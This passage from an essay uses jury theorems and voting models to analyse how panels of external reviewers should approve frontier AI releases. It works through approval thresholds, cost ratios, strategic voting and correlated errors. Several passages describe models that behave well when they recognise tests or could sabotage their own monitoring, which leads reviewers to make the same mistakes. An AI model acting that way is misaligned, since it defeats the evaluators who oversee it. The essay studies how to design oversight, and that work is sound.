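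By the same arithmetic, a majority is less accurate than a single reviewer when each reviewer is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. This weakness can be hard to spot, because a reviewer can be right about most releases and still be wrong about most of the dangerous ones.

Suppose each reviewer correctly approves 90% of acceptable releases but catches only 40% of unacceptable ones. Out of 1,000 releases, 100 of them unacceptable, one reviewer would judge 850 correctly, and a majority of five would judge about 924 correctly. But the majority would stop only about 32 of the unacceptable releases, while the single reviewer would stop 40. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia also presents a version of the theorem that requires reviewers to be right more than half the time in each kind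 of case. Reviewers of frontier models could well fail to meet that condition, because a dangerous model that behaves well when it recognises a test could mislead most of them.

### What an approval tells us

Accuracy is the probability of a correct verdict given the facts about a release. Someone reading a verdict wants to know the probability that the release is acceptable given that verdict, which depends on both the reviewers' accuracy and how common unacceptable releases are. In the example, one reviewer's approval lowers the chance that a release is unacceptable from 10% to 2.7%.

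With five reviewers, the majority approves about 848 of the 900 acceptable releases and 5.8 of the 100 unacceptable ones. A release that the majority approves therefore has about a 0.7% chance of being unacceptable. When the majority rejects a release, it is right 64% of the time, compared with 31% for a single reviewer.

A reader who knows how the votes split can say more. List (2004), in *On the significance of the absolute margin*, generalises a formula of Condorcet's. If r is the chance beforehand that a release is acceptable, and approvals outnumber rejections by m, the chance that it is acceptable after the vote is

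r / (r + (1 − r) × ((1 − p)/p)ᵐ).

Each rejection cancels one approval, so the formula uses only the margin between them, not the size of the panel. If jurors are all equally competent, a vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because the margin is 14 rather than 12. A 3–2 approval by the five reviewers is exactly as strong evidence as a single reviewer's approval. The table shows what the different votes would mean over 1,000 releases.

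| Vote for release | Releases with this vote | Of these, unacceptable | Chance that such a release is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 295 | 0.03 | 0.01% |
| 4–1 | 369 | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| 3–2 | 189 | 5.1 | 2.7% |
| Any majority | 854 | 5.8 | 0.7% |

Nearly nine in ten of the panel's false approvals come from 3–2 votes. If the panel announces only "approved", readers can't tell which approvals to worry about. The tiny figure for unanimous approvals depends heavily on the reviewers' errors being independent, and would be far too low if they shared mistakes.

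List also shows that the margin is no longer enough to interpret a vote if reviewers are better at judging one kind of case than the other. Suppose they approve 90% of acceptable releases and reject 60% of unacceptable ones. If a release had a 10% chance of being unacceptable before the vote, a 3–2 approval would raise that chance to 26%. These reviewers seldom reject an acceptable release, so two rejections are stronger evidence than three approvals. Interpreting a split vote therefore requires knowing both accuracy rates.

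Even a good panel will often disagree. The five reviewers in the example would be unanimous on only about a third of releases and would split three to two on about a quarter. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) studies how often a panel splits with at least two votes on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet the panel splits this way about 61% of the time.

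Sasahara and colleagues found that if each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split, however large the panel. Below 80%, splits become more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough, starting at 14 members if each adviser is right 70% of the time and at 6 if each is right 60% of the time. Their analysis was meant for AI advisers, but the mathematics applies equally to human reviewers. A developer couldn't dismiss a panel as incompetent merely because its members often disagreed.

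### Reviewers of unequal competence

Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. A majority of the five is right 78.6% of the time. *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem* (2000) compares the majority with a member picked at random, who here would be right only 66% of the time. But the majority is much less accurate than the best reviewer alone. The others outvote the best reviewer on about 21% of releases, and in more than three-quarters of those cases the best reviewer was right.

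A better rule gives more weight to more competent reviewers. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) derive the best weights for reviewers whose errors are independent. Each reviewer's weight should be proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the reviewer is right. The group then chooses the option with the greater total weight.

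The weights are logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. An approval from the expert, whose accuracy is 0.9, multiplies the odds that a release is acceptable by 9, and a rejection from a reviewer with an accuracy of 0.6 divides them by 1.5. Four such rejections divide the odds by about 5, so the expert's approval still outweighs them. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the group can add up weights of 2.20 for the expert and 0.41 for each of the others. It would take six reviewers at 0.6, all in agreement, to outweigh the expert.

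These weights maximise accuracy if both answers are equally likely beforehand. If one answer is more likely, or one kind of error is worse, the weights stay the same but the group should require a larger or smaller majority.

Weaker reviewers can make a group more accurate if votes are weighted by skill. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three members who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either expert alone, but the best weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. That vote follows the two experts when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

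Small differences in competence can change which decision rule is best. If three reviewers are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the group is most accurate when the strongest decides alone. If the weakest improves to 65%, the group is most accurate when all three have equal votes. Choosing between these rules would require knowing whether that reviewer is right 55% or 65% of the time.

Nobody knows how competent today's evaluators of frontier models are. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that when competence is unknown, no single rule is best for every possible set of reviewers, so the group has to estimate the weights from past cases. With short records, the results are absurd, since a reviewer who was right in all of three past cases has an estimated competence of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. Even 20 cases leave a lot of doubt.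 If a reviewer was right in 16 of them, a 95% confidence interval for their true competence runs from about 56% to 94%, and the weight at the top of that range is about eleven times the weight at the bottom.

When reviewers have short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, the estimated competence minus one half. It is never infinite, but it undervalues an outstanding reviewer. Even with accurate estimates, the reviewer at 0.9 would get a weight of 0.4 and the four at 0.6 would get 0.1 each, so the four voting together could tie with the stronger reviewer, whose vote should outweigh theirs.

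A record also requires somebody to establish which past verdicts were right, and the outcome of a release doesn't settle that. Grofman and colleagues describe counting how often each member agrees with the majority instead, much as a teacher without an answer key could mark an exam by comparing the students' answers. If the reviewers are independent and mostly competent, this gives a usable estimate of each one's accuracy. But it would overrate a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as everyone else and underrate one who alone notices a danger.

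A panel could instead give equal votes to its most competent members and none to the others. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* examines this type of rule. Under such a rule, the organisers would need to know only which members are competent enough to vote, which seems about as much as anyone can know at present. The rule would also avoid false precision about how much better one organisation is than another.

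### Checking the same claim or different claims

All these gains depend on reviewers judging the same question. Suppose a developer's safety argument rests on four claims, all of which must be true for the release to be acceptable, and four reviewers take one claim each. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the chance that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. One mistaken rejection is enough to fail the review, so an acceptable release would fail 59% of the time. If one of the claims is false, its reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, and nobody else is checking that claim.

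If three reviewers check each claim and the majority decides, the chance of getting all four verdicts right rises to 64%. With five reviewers per claim, it rises to 79%. But three reviewers per claim means 12 separate checks instead of 4, and five means 20.

Dividing the work still makes sense when reviewers are scarce. If exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, five reviewers who all check the same claim will probably be checking a sound one. Their majority finds the flaw only about 24% of the time, while four reviewers who each check a different claim find it 80% of the time. It is therefore sensible to assign one reviewer to each claim first, then add more where a mistake would do the most damage. In Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, for instance, a second opinion would be especially valuable on whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt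 at subversion, because the evidence for other claims depends on it.

OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks, so four favourable reports would not mean that all four had reached the same conclusion independently. If Transluce found OpenAI's alignment tests sound and Apollo found no sign of covert subversion, each finding would rest mainly on one organisation's judgement.

### Are more reviewers always better?

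More reviewers don't always help, even if their errors are independent. Adding a second or fourth equally competent reviewer does not make a majority vote more accurate if the group settles ties by tossing a coin, though a tie may still be a useful reason to investigate further. Each additional pair of reviewers also improves accuracy by less than the previous pair. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, going from one reviewer to three adds almost ten percentage points of accuracy, but going from seven to nine adds less than one and a half. Grofman and colleagues calculate that 13 such reviewers are enough for a majority to be right more than 99% of the time. Few if any frontier models have had 13 qualified outside organisations examine the same question.

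The larger problem is that a panel may run out of good reviewers. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two reviewers who are each right 60% of the time lowers that to 86.9%. Adding two who are each right 70% of the time raises it to 90.8%, although they too are weaker than the existing members. In a simple majority vote, two newcomers improve any odd-sized panel of reviewers who are right 80% of the time only if each newcomer is right more than two-thirds of the time. Below that level, they overturn more correct one-vote majorities than incorrect ones.

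Optimal weights would remove this danger by giving a weak reviewer a small vote instead of a full one, but setting them requires knowing how competent each reviewer is, and that is unknown. Adding reviewers also does little to make up for a lack of skill. It would take about sixty independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time to match the majority vote of five who are each right 80% of the time. An organiser who can find only a handful of people able to judge whether a model could sabotage its own monitoring would do better to use a small panel of those people than to add generalists.

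Reviewers may also compete for time and access. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, and a developer's engineers can answer only so many questions before a launch. Suppose one reviewer with full access is right 80% of the time, while three reviewers who split that access each do a less thorough review. The majority of the three is more accurate than the single reviewer only if each is right more than about 71% of the time. If each is right only 65% of the time, the majority is right about 72% of the time, and the developer would learn more by giving one reviewer all the access.

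## How many approvals should a release need?

If the five reviewers in the example decide by simple majority, they approve 5.8% of unacceptable releases and reject 5.8% of acceptable ones. A stricter rule stops more unacceptable releases but also more acceptable ones, so the right number of approvals depends on how bad each error would be. Someone who thinks a dangerous release would be far worse than a delayed one may want to require four approvals, or all five.

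### Everyone, a majority or anyone

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways for a pair of people to judge projects. In a "hierarchy" both must approve a project, and in a "polyarchy" either can approve it alone. If two reviewers are each right 80% of the time, requiring both approvals lets through 64% of acceptable releases and 4% of unacceptable ones. Requiring only one approval lets through 96% of acceptable releases and 36% of unacceptable ones.

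These rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so choosing between them means deciding what should happen after a split vote. In the example, the two votes cancel out, so nine in ten releases with a split vote are acceptable, the same share as before the review. Requiring both approvals, as the joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI does on paper, makes sense if wrongly approving the tenth release would do more harm than wrongly rejecting the other nine.

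In a 1984 working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring polyarchy were more plausible. They were writing about economic projects in general, and their judgement does not apply to frontier models because one could do harm many times greater than the profit from a good release.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to committees in which at least k of n members must approve. The members want the same thing but make mistakes, and they tell one another only "yes" or "no". The table applies these rules to the five reviewers, assuming that their errors are independent and that 100 of every 1,000 releases are unacceptable.

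| Approvals required | Unacceptable releases approved | Acceptable releases rejected | False approvals per 1,000 releases | False rejections per 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% | 67 | 0.3 |
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.67% | 26 | 6 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8 | 52 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 26.3% | 0.7 | 236 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.03% | 67.2% | 0.03 | 605 |

A panel that requires unanimity approves about one in 3,000 unacceptable releases, but it rejects two-thirds of acceptable ones. The first figure again depends on the reviewers making independent errors, and it would be much too low if the developer influenced all of them. *When Consensus Acquits*, a study of courts whose judges may have been captured, points out that a captured court is hardest to tell from an honest one when the judges are unanimous. Its example is the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish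 court that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

Unanimity becomes harder to achieve as a panel grows. A nine-member panel that required it would reject 87% of acceptable releases. Sah and Stiglitz show that a larger panel should require more approvals, but that the requirement should grow more slowly than the panel. If members are as likely to approve an unacceptable release as to reject an acceptable one, the requirement should rise by about one for every two members added. Requiring six approvals from nine reviewers instead of four from five cuts false approvals from 0.67% to 0.31% and false rejections from 26.3% to 8.6%. A larger panel can therefore reduce both errors, while requiring more approvals from the same panel reduces false approvals but increases false rejections.

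### Putting a price on the two errors

The average cost of a rule's mistakes has two parts. One is the chance that a release is acceptable, times the rate of false rejection, times the cost of a false rejection. The other is the chance that it is unacceptable, times the rate of false approval, times the cost of a false approval. Dividing both parts by the chance that a release is acceptable and by the cost of a false rejection gives a simpler measure:

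loss = false rejection rate + κ × false approval rate,

where

κ = (chance unacceptable / chance acceptable) × (cost of a false approval / cost of a false rejection).

The first fraction is the prior odds that a release is unacceptable, and the second is the cost ratio. If one release in ten is unacceptable, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so κ is the cost ratio divided by nine. A panel that rejects every release has a loss of 1, because it rejects all the acceptable releases and approves none of the unacceptable ones.

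| Approvals required | Loss at cost ratio 9 (κ = 1) | Loss at cost ratio 90 (κ = 10) | Loss at cost ratio 900 (κ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.67 | 6.72 | 67.2 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.27 | 2.63 | 26.3 |
| 3 of 5 | **0.12** | 0.64 | 5.85 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.27 | **0.33** | 0.93 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | **0.70** |

With five reviewers, requiring three approvals is best if a false approval is 9 times as bad as a false rejection. Requiring four is best if it is 90 times as bad, and requiring all five is best if it is 900 times as bad.

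Requiring four approvals instead of three affects only releases with a 3–2 vote. Among these, there are 36 acceptable releases for each unacceptable one, so the fourth approval is worth requiring if a false approval is more than 36 times as bad as a false rejection. Among releases with a 4–1 vote, there are 576 acceptable ones for each unacceptable one, so unanimity is worth requiring only if a false approval is more than 576 times as bad.

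Even when all five reviewers must approve, one unacceptable release gets through for every 9,216 acceptable ones. Anyone who puts the cost ratio above 9,216 should therefore refuse a release even if all five approve it, and ask for more or better reviewers. Similarly, at a ratio of 90, one reviewer is not enough, because a single reviewer approves one unacceptable release for every 36 acceptable ones.

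The best rule also depends on how common unacceptable releases are. At a cost ratio of 90, a majority is enough if one release in 100 is unacceptable, but approval should be unanimous if half are. As models become more dangerous, a rule once strict enough may become too lax, even if the reviewers and everyone's values stay the same. Better reviewers reduce the need for a strict rule. If each were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, four approvals out of five would be enough even at a cost ratio of 900.

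Lenient reviewers need a stricter approval rule. Suppose each approves 90% of acceptable releases but catches only 60% of unacceptable ones. A majority rule would then be best only if approving an unacceptable release were at most about 3 times as bad as rejecting an acceptable one. If it were 90 times as bad, the panel would have to be unanimous, and it would still approve 1% of unacceptable releases and reject 41% of acceptable ones. This case may be more realistic than the one with equal error rates, because models can recognise tests.

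There is some experimental evidence that choosing the voting rule to minimise loss works. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models vote on whether factual claims, mathematics solutions, computer programs and answers to questions were correct. They estimated the models' error rates on half the items, chose the number of approvals that should minimise the loss, and tested it on the other half. On average, the loss was about 13% lower than with a simple majority, even though the calculation ignored shared errors. But Li and Hai tried values of κ only from 0.25 to 4, and they already knew which items were correct. A panel judging frontier models would probably face a much larger κ and have little past evidence from which to estimate anyone's error rate.

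### Who should set the cost ratio?

The prior odds are a matter of fact, even if nobody knows them well, but the cost ratio is mostly a value judgement because it compares harms to some people with benefits to others.

Developers are badly placed to make that comparison. A developer loses revenue when a panel rejects an acceptable model, but people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophic release, so the developer's ratio will tend to be too low. Reviewers may have the opposite bias if they expect more blame for a disaster than for a model the public never gets to use. A legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, is probably the best candidate because it represents the people who would bear each kind of loss. A developer that sets up a voluntary panel could at least publish the ratio it used.

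Whoever sets the ratio should do so before the reviewers vote. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a 4–1 result can argue afterwards for a ratio that reverses it. Once the ratio is set, the reviewers can concentrate on whether the risk is below the agreed limit. If they also vote to reject whenever they feel slightly unsure because false approvals are worse, they count the same concern twice and reject more acceptable releases than the ratio justifies.

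People don't have to agree on an exact cost ratio, κ. Li and Hai suggest starting with a plausible range for κ and checking whether the same rule is best throughout. In the example, requiring four of five approvals is best whether κ is 50 or 500. The answer is less stable if the prior odds are also uncertain. If the share of releases that are unacceptable could be anywhere from one in 20 to one in five, the best rule over the same range of κ varies from a majority to unanimity.

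The harm from a false approval should be weighted by the probability of a catastrophe, because most unacceptable releases would probably go well. Suppose an unacceptable release has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people, which is an expected 10,000 deaths. If a false rejection delays a medical use of the model that would have saved 300 lives, the ratio of the two harms is about 33, and a majority of the five reviewers is enough. If the delayed use would have saved 30 lives, the ratio is about 333, and four of the five should have to approve. These figures are invented, but they show that someone can take catastrophic risk seriously and still oppose unanimity if they think delay does enough harm.

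Delaying a release can lead to deaths and can also reduce safety. A model that finds security flaws could help defenders repair them before attackers get a similar tool, so rejecting it may leave many systems exposed for longer. Developers also argue that if they hold back, a less careful competitor will release first. That may sometimes be true, but every developer can make the same argument. If each lowers its cost ratio in response to the others, they may all release models under a weaker rule than any of them would have chosen for the whole industry.

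Review delays every release, not only those the panel wrongly rejects. Sah and Stiglitz therefore treat slow decisions as a separate disadvantage, which includes the possibility that a competitor acts first. If five reviewers work in parallel and each needs 20 business days, the panel can vote after 20 business days whether it requires three approvals or five, so review time is no reason to prefer either rule.

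If the reviewers work one after another and stop at the first rejection, as in a hierarchy, an acceptable release may take 100 business days to pass. But the panel in the example would average about 3.2 reviews per release instead of 5, because many releases would fail early. Sequential review may make sense when qualified reviewers are scarce and speed matters little, and parallel review when delay could itself cause harm.

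### When reviewers have a reason not to vote honestly

These calculations assume that all reviewers vote according to their own findings. If approval must be unanimous, a reviewer may have a reason to vote differently, even if all five want only the correct decision.

If one reviewer has doubts about a release, their vote changes the result only if all four colleagues approve, since otherwise the panel rejects the release anyway. The reviewer should therefore decide as if the other four approve. The findings are then four to one in favour, and there are 576 acceptable releases for each unacceptable one, so the release should go ahead if the panel's cost ratio is 9 or 90. This gives the reviewer a reason to discount their doubts and approve.

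Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that honest voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium in their model. Even when all members want the better decision, at least one could do better by changing only their own vote. But it isn't an equilibrium for everyone to suppress their doubts either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument for discounting one's doubts works only if the other members are voting honestly. If they approve whatever they find, their approvals carry no information.

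*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyzes how strategic jurors would vote when a conviction must be unanimous. It shows that this rule may lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, although many people expect it to protect the innocent while letting more guilty people go. It also shows that a larger jury may convict innocent defendants more often.

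Their reasoning gives the same results for the panel in the example. With a cost ratio of 9, the five reviewers are in equilibrium if those with doubts approve about 56% of the time. A panel that requires unanimity then approves 11% of unacceptable releases and rejects 37% of acceptable ones, while majority rule with honest votes would get 5.8% of each kind wrong. The rate of false approval would be 7.9% with three strategic reviewers and 13.2% with nine, and would approach about 16% as the panel grew. A regulator who required unanimity as a precaution could get almost twice as many false approvals as under majority rule.

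The problem arises because the rule doesn't fit the cost ratio. At a ratio of 900, unanimity is the best rule for these reviewers. A reviewer with doubts should then vote to reject, because 576 acceptable releases don't justify one unacceptable one. At a ratio of 9, the reviewers can vote honestly if the panel decides by majority. Reviewers therefore have no reason to hide their doubts if they agree with the ratio behind the rule and the rule is the best one for that ratio.

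Sah and Stiglitz had concluded in 1988 that strategic reviewers would vote honestly if each was more likely than not to approve a good project and to reject a bad one. But they compared honest voting only with always voting against one's evidence. They did not consider approving a project regardless of the evidence, which is what tempts a reviewer when approval must be unanimous.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people do give in to this temptation. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put volunteers in groups of three or six and gave each a private clue about which of two states was true. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous to "convict", and some could discuss the case before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even though their own clue pointed to innocence. The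 theory explained individual votes well but predicted the groups' decisions less well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that unanimity can distort votes than it is for any particular error rate.

Professional reviewers may also behave differently from volunteers. They may not think through what their colleagues' votes imply, or they may care about giving an honest opinion regardless of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even a small concern for honesty can outweigh strategy in a large group, where one vote almost never changes the result. This argument is weaker for a panel of five because, under unanimity, a reviewer's vote decides whether an acceptable release is approved 41% of the time if the others vote honestly. But a reviewer who has to publish findings under their own name may have a stronger reason to be honest.

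*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by changing their model to allow either mistrials or communication between jurors before they vote. An earlier version of the paper (1997) identifies general conditions under which these changes make honest voting an equilibrium. It also finds that when jurors vote honestly, unanimity gives a lower probability of error than any other rule.

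The equivalent of a mistrial would be further investigation. If a single rejection leads to more tests that settle the question correctly, instead of stopping the release for good, a reviewer with doubts has less to lose by voting honestly. In the example with a cost ratio of 90, the reviewer should report the doubts as long as the extra tests cost less than about a sixth as much as a false rejection. A panel that wanted unanimous approval could therefore reduce the pressure to conform by treating a first dissent as a request for more evidence.

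Discussion also helps by making the formal approval rule matter little, as long as everyone accepts the same cost ratio. If the five reviewers share their findings honestly and learn that they favour release by four to one, all five should approve when the ratio is 90. The panel then makes the same errors as an honest panel that requires four approvals. With a ratio of 9, all five would approve after learning that they favour release by three to two.

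It matters more if one member is more cautious than the others. Suppose that member uses a ratio of 900 and will approve only if nobody has any doubts, while the other four use 90. A colleague with a doubt then has a reason to keep quiet about it, to avoid losing the cautious member's vote. Timothy Feddersen said in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), a report on his research, that unanimity didn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. A panel is more likely to have an honest discussion if its members first agree on which standard they are applying.

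### When several developers can release similar models

Even a developer with a strict panel controls only its own model. If five developers have trained similar models and the main danger is that anyone gains access to such a model, one release is enough to cause the harm. The industry then works like a panel that needs only one approval.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne strain of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. This can happen even if none of the scientists is reckless or selfish. When several people can each act alone and any of them may misjudge the consequences, the one who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits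 or underestimates the danger.

Suppose the five developers' models are all unacceptable and each developer recognises this 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases its model is 67%. With twenty developers, it would be almost 99%. In their 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz likewise found that the chance that somebody accepts a project, good or bad, approaches 100% as the number of units that can accept it grows. Each of the five developers would have to recognise an unacceptable model almost 99% of the time to bring the risk down to 5.8%, the same as with a majority panel.

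Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg discuss three remedies. The simplest is for the parties to share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. A developer that had missed a way around its safeguards might learn of it from a competitor. But companies may not want to tell one another about weaknesses in their products or details of their methods.

Developers that can't talk to each other can still take account of what the others' inaction implies. If a developer thinks its model is acceptable but knows that four equally competent developers have judged similar models and held them back, the figures in the example give an 88% chance that its model is unacceptable. The developer should therefore discount its own confidence, just as a reviewer has reason to discount their own doubts when release requires unanimous approval. The inference fails if the others held back for different reasons, such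 as a lack of computing power or an unfinished product. A developer that wants to release has an incentive to assume that the others had such reasons.

The remaining remedy is deference. Under what the three philosophers call a principle of conformity, a party follows the group instead of acting on its own judgement, for instance by accepting a majority view or the decision of a common institution. This works even for a developer that won't change its opinion, as long as it keeps to the agreement. But the lone dissenter is sometimes right. And if the agreement lets any one party veto a release, the problem reverses, because the most pessimistic party then decides.

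Separate panels can reduce the problem without a common institution. Sah and Stiglitz analysed an organisation in which any of several units can accept a project once several people in that unit have approved it. Suppose each of the five developers must get approval from its own panel of five reviewers. If the panels decide by majority, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them approves an unacceptable model. If they require four approvals out of five, the chance falls to 3.3%. The public would still be very likely to get access to an acceptable model, because all five panels would reject it only about once in 800 cases.

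The case for strict panels is therefore stronger when several developers have similar models, at least for the public, though a developer whose acceptable model is rejected would still lose sales to a competitor whose model is approved. The calculation also assumes that the 25 reviewers make mistakes independently. But today the same few organisations examine several developers' models, and if METR overlooked a danger in one company's model, it might well overlook the same danger in the others.

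## What happens when reviewers make the same mistakes?

The five reviewers in the example would all miss an unacceptable release about once in 3,000 cases if their errors were independent, and once in five if they always made the same mistakes. Real panels probably fall in between, and reviewers can share many of their mistakes without speaking to each other.

### How separate reviewers go wrong together

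The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls anything that affects several people's judgements a common cause, and it can mislead all of them at once. Reviewers of frontier models have many common causes of error.

Reviewers can make the same mistakes because they all depend on evidence from the developer. If a company's monitoring records leave out one of the places where its staff use a model, every reviewer who relies on the records will miss what the model did there. Evaluators may also use the same tests. A biology test that is too hard in areas that matter little to the risk could make a dangerous model look harmless to everyone who runs it.

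The Encyclopedia adds shared concepts, methods and hypotheses to the list. In a small field, most reviewers have read the same papers and may make the same assumptions. For example, if they all assume that a model can't plan sabotage without writing the plan down, none of them will look for a plan that leaves no written trace. Shared circumstances can also cause shared mistakes. The Encyclopedia gives noise and heat as examples, and a tight launch deadline could have a similar effect on a panel of evaluators.

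AI tools are a newer source of shared mistakes. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack left much of the reading to AI agents. Two teams that gave the same records to the same AI model would probably overlook some of the same passages, even if they worked in different countries.

The most worrying cause of shared mistakes may be the model under review. If a model reliably behaves better when it recognises a test, as METR feared Claude Opus 4.6 did, reviewers from different organisations could design their own tests, use different tools, and still get the same misleading result.

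When reviewers' errors share a cause, the errors are usually positively correlated. For example, if one reviewer approves an unacceptable release, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the other reviewers are more likely to have been misled too.

### Why competence and independence rarely hold together

Jury theorems can allow for common causes by treating different kinds of case separately. Errors are *conditionally independent* if, once we know the facts that affect all the reviewers, learning that one reviewer made a mistake doesn't change the probability that another did. The only such fact included in the previous sections' calculations was whether the release was acceptable, which isn't enough if some unacceptable models recognise tests and others don't.

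Suppose that 75 of 100 unacceptable models behave the same way in tests as in use, and each reviewer rejects 95% of them. The other 25 behave well when tested, and each reviewer rejects only 35% of those. Each reviewer still catches 80 of the 100 on average, as in the earlier example. If errors are independent within each group, a majority vote of five reviewers catches nearly all of the 75 but only about 6 of the 25. The five therefore catch about 81 models, while a panel with fully independent errors would catch 94. Adding many more reviewers would reduce the total to 75, because a majority would approve every model in the second group.

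Franz Dietrich described the general problem in 2008. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, reviewers' errors are likely to be independent only if we hold fixed as many common causes as possible. But doing this separates out some kinds of case in which the evidence is misleading and reviewers are usually wrong. Reviewers are likely to be competent only if we average over many kinds of case, which makes their errors dependent. In the example, reviewers are competent across all 100 releases, but their errors are correlated. Within the group of 25, their errors are independent, but they are wrong 65% of the time.

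Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann later proved a *competence-sensitive jury theorem* that avoids this conflict. It still assumes conditional independence but allows reviewers to be wrong more often than right in some kinds of case. Cases in which their accuracy is a given amount above 50% must be at least as common as cases in which it is the same amount below 50%. For example, an accuracy of 65% must be at least as common as one of 35%. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as an odd-sized panel grows. Its reliability approaches the share of cases in which reviewers' accuracy is above 50%, plus half the share in which it is exactly 50%. This limit is below 100% unless reviewers are right more often than wrong in every kind of case.

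The example with 25 deceptive models doesn't meet this condition. Reviewers are right 35% of the time about a quarter of the models, and there are no models about which they are right 65% of the time. That is why a very large panel does worse than a single reviewer. The theorem's guarantee that additional reviewers help therefore applies only if misleading cases are rare or mild enough, and nobody can assume that with models that recognise tests.

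### Following a leader

Early work on correlated votes focused on how voters influence one another. In 1989, Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong published a model in which voters sometimes copy an opinion leader. According to *Bridging Dependence*, if each voter follows the leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgement, and the leader is as competent as everyone else, the correlation between any two votes is π². A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and a correlation of 1 means that they always vote the same way.

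A well-known evaluator who publishes first could play this role for a panel. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and follow the leader half the time, the correlation between their votes is 0.25. Their majority is wrong about 14.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% if they all judge independently. The majority's error rate rises to 14.7% with nine reviewers and approaches 20% with a very large panel. When the leader is wrong, each reviewer has only a 40% chance of being right, so the majority of a large panel will almost certainly be wrong too. If reviewers followed the leader less than 37.5% of the time, the majority of a large enough panel would almost certainly be right even when the leader was wrong.

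In 1992, Krishna Ladha instead used the correlations between pairs of voters. According to *Bridging Dependence*, his results require the average correlation to stay within limits. A practical advantage is that nobody has to identify a leader or know who influenced whom. But different patterns of correlation can have the same average and quite different effects on a majority vote.

### A shared factor, step by step

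Li and Hai use a model from credit risk. Lenders need to know how likely it is that many borrowers will default at the same time, as they might in a recession. Similarly, several reviewers may fail together because they share a source of error.

Each reviewer gets a score for each case, and a high score means that they are likely to be misled. For reviewer i, the score is

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ.

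W is the factor that all reviewers share, and eᵢ is specific to reviewer i. Both are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The *latent correlation*, ρ, measures how much the shared factor drives the scores, and ranges from 0, where the reviewers' errors are independent, to 1, where they are identical.

A reviewer makes a mistake if their score, which follows a standard normal distribution, is above a cut-off. For a reviewer who is right with probability p, the cut-off is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, the cut-off is about 0.84, because 80% of the distribution lies below that point.

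Once W is known, the reviewers' errors are independent again, and each reviewer is wrong with probability

q(W) = Φ((√ρ × W − Φ⁻¹(p)) / √(1 − ρ)).

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, q is about 1% when W is −1, 42% when W is 1, and 79% when W is 2. So nearly all reviewers are right together in most cases and wrong together in a few. Averaged over all values of W, q is still 20%.

The chance that all five reviewers approve an unacceptable release is the average of q(W)⁵ over all values of W. This is about 2.4%, roughly 75 times the 0.03% chance if their errors were independent.

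For a very large panel, the share of members who are wrong will be close to q(W), so the majority is wrong whenever q(W) is above one half. This happens when W is greater than Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ. The probability that the majority is wrong therefore approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

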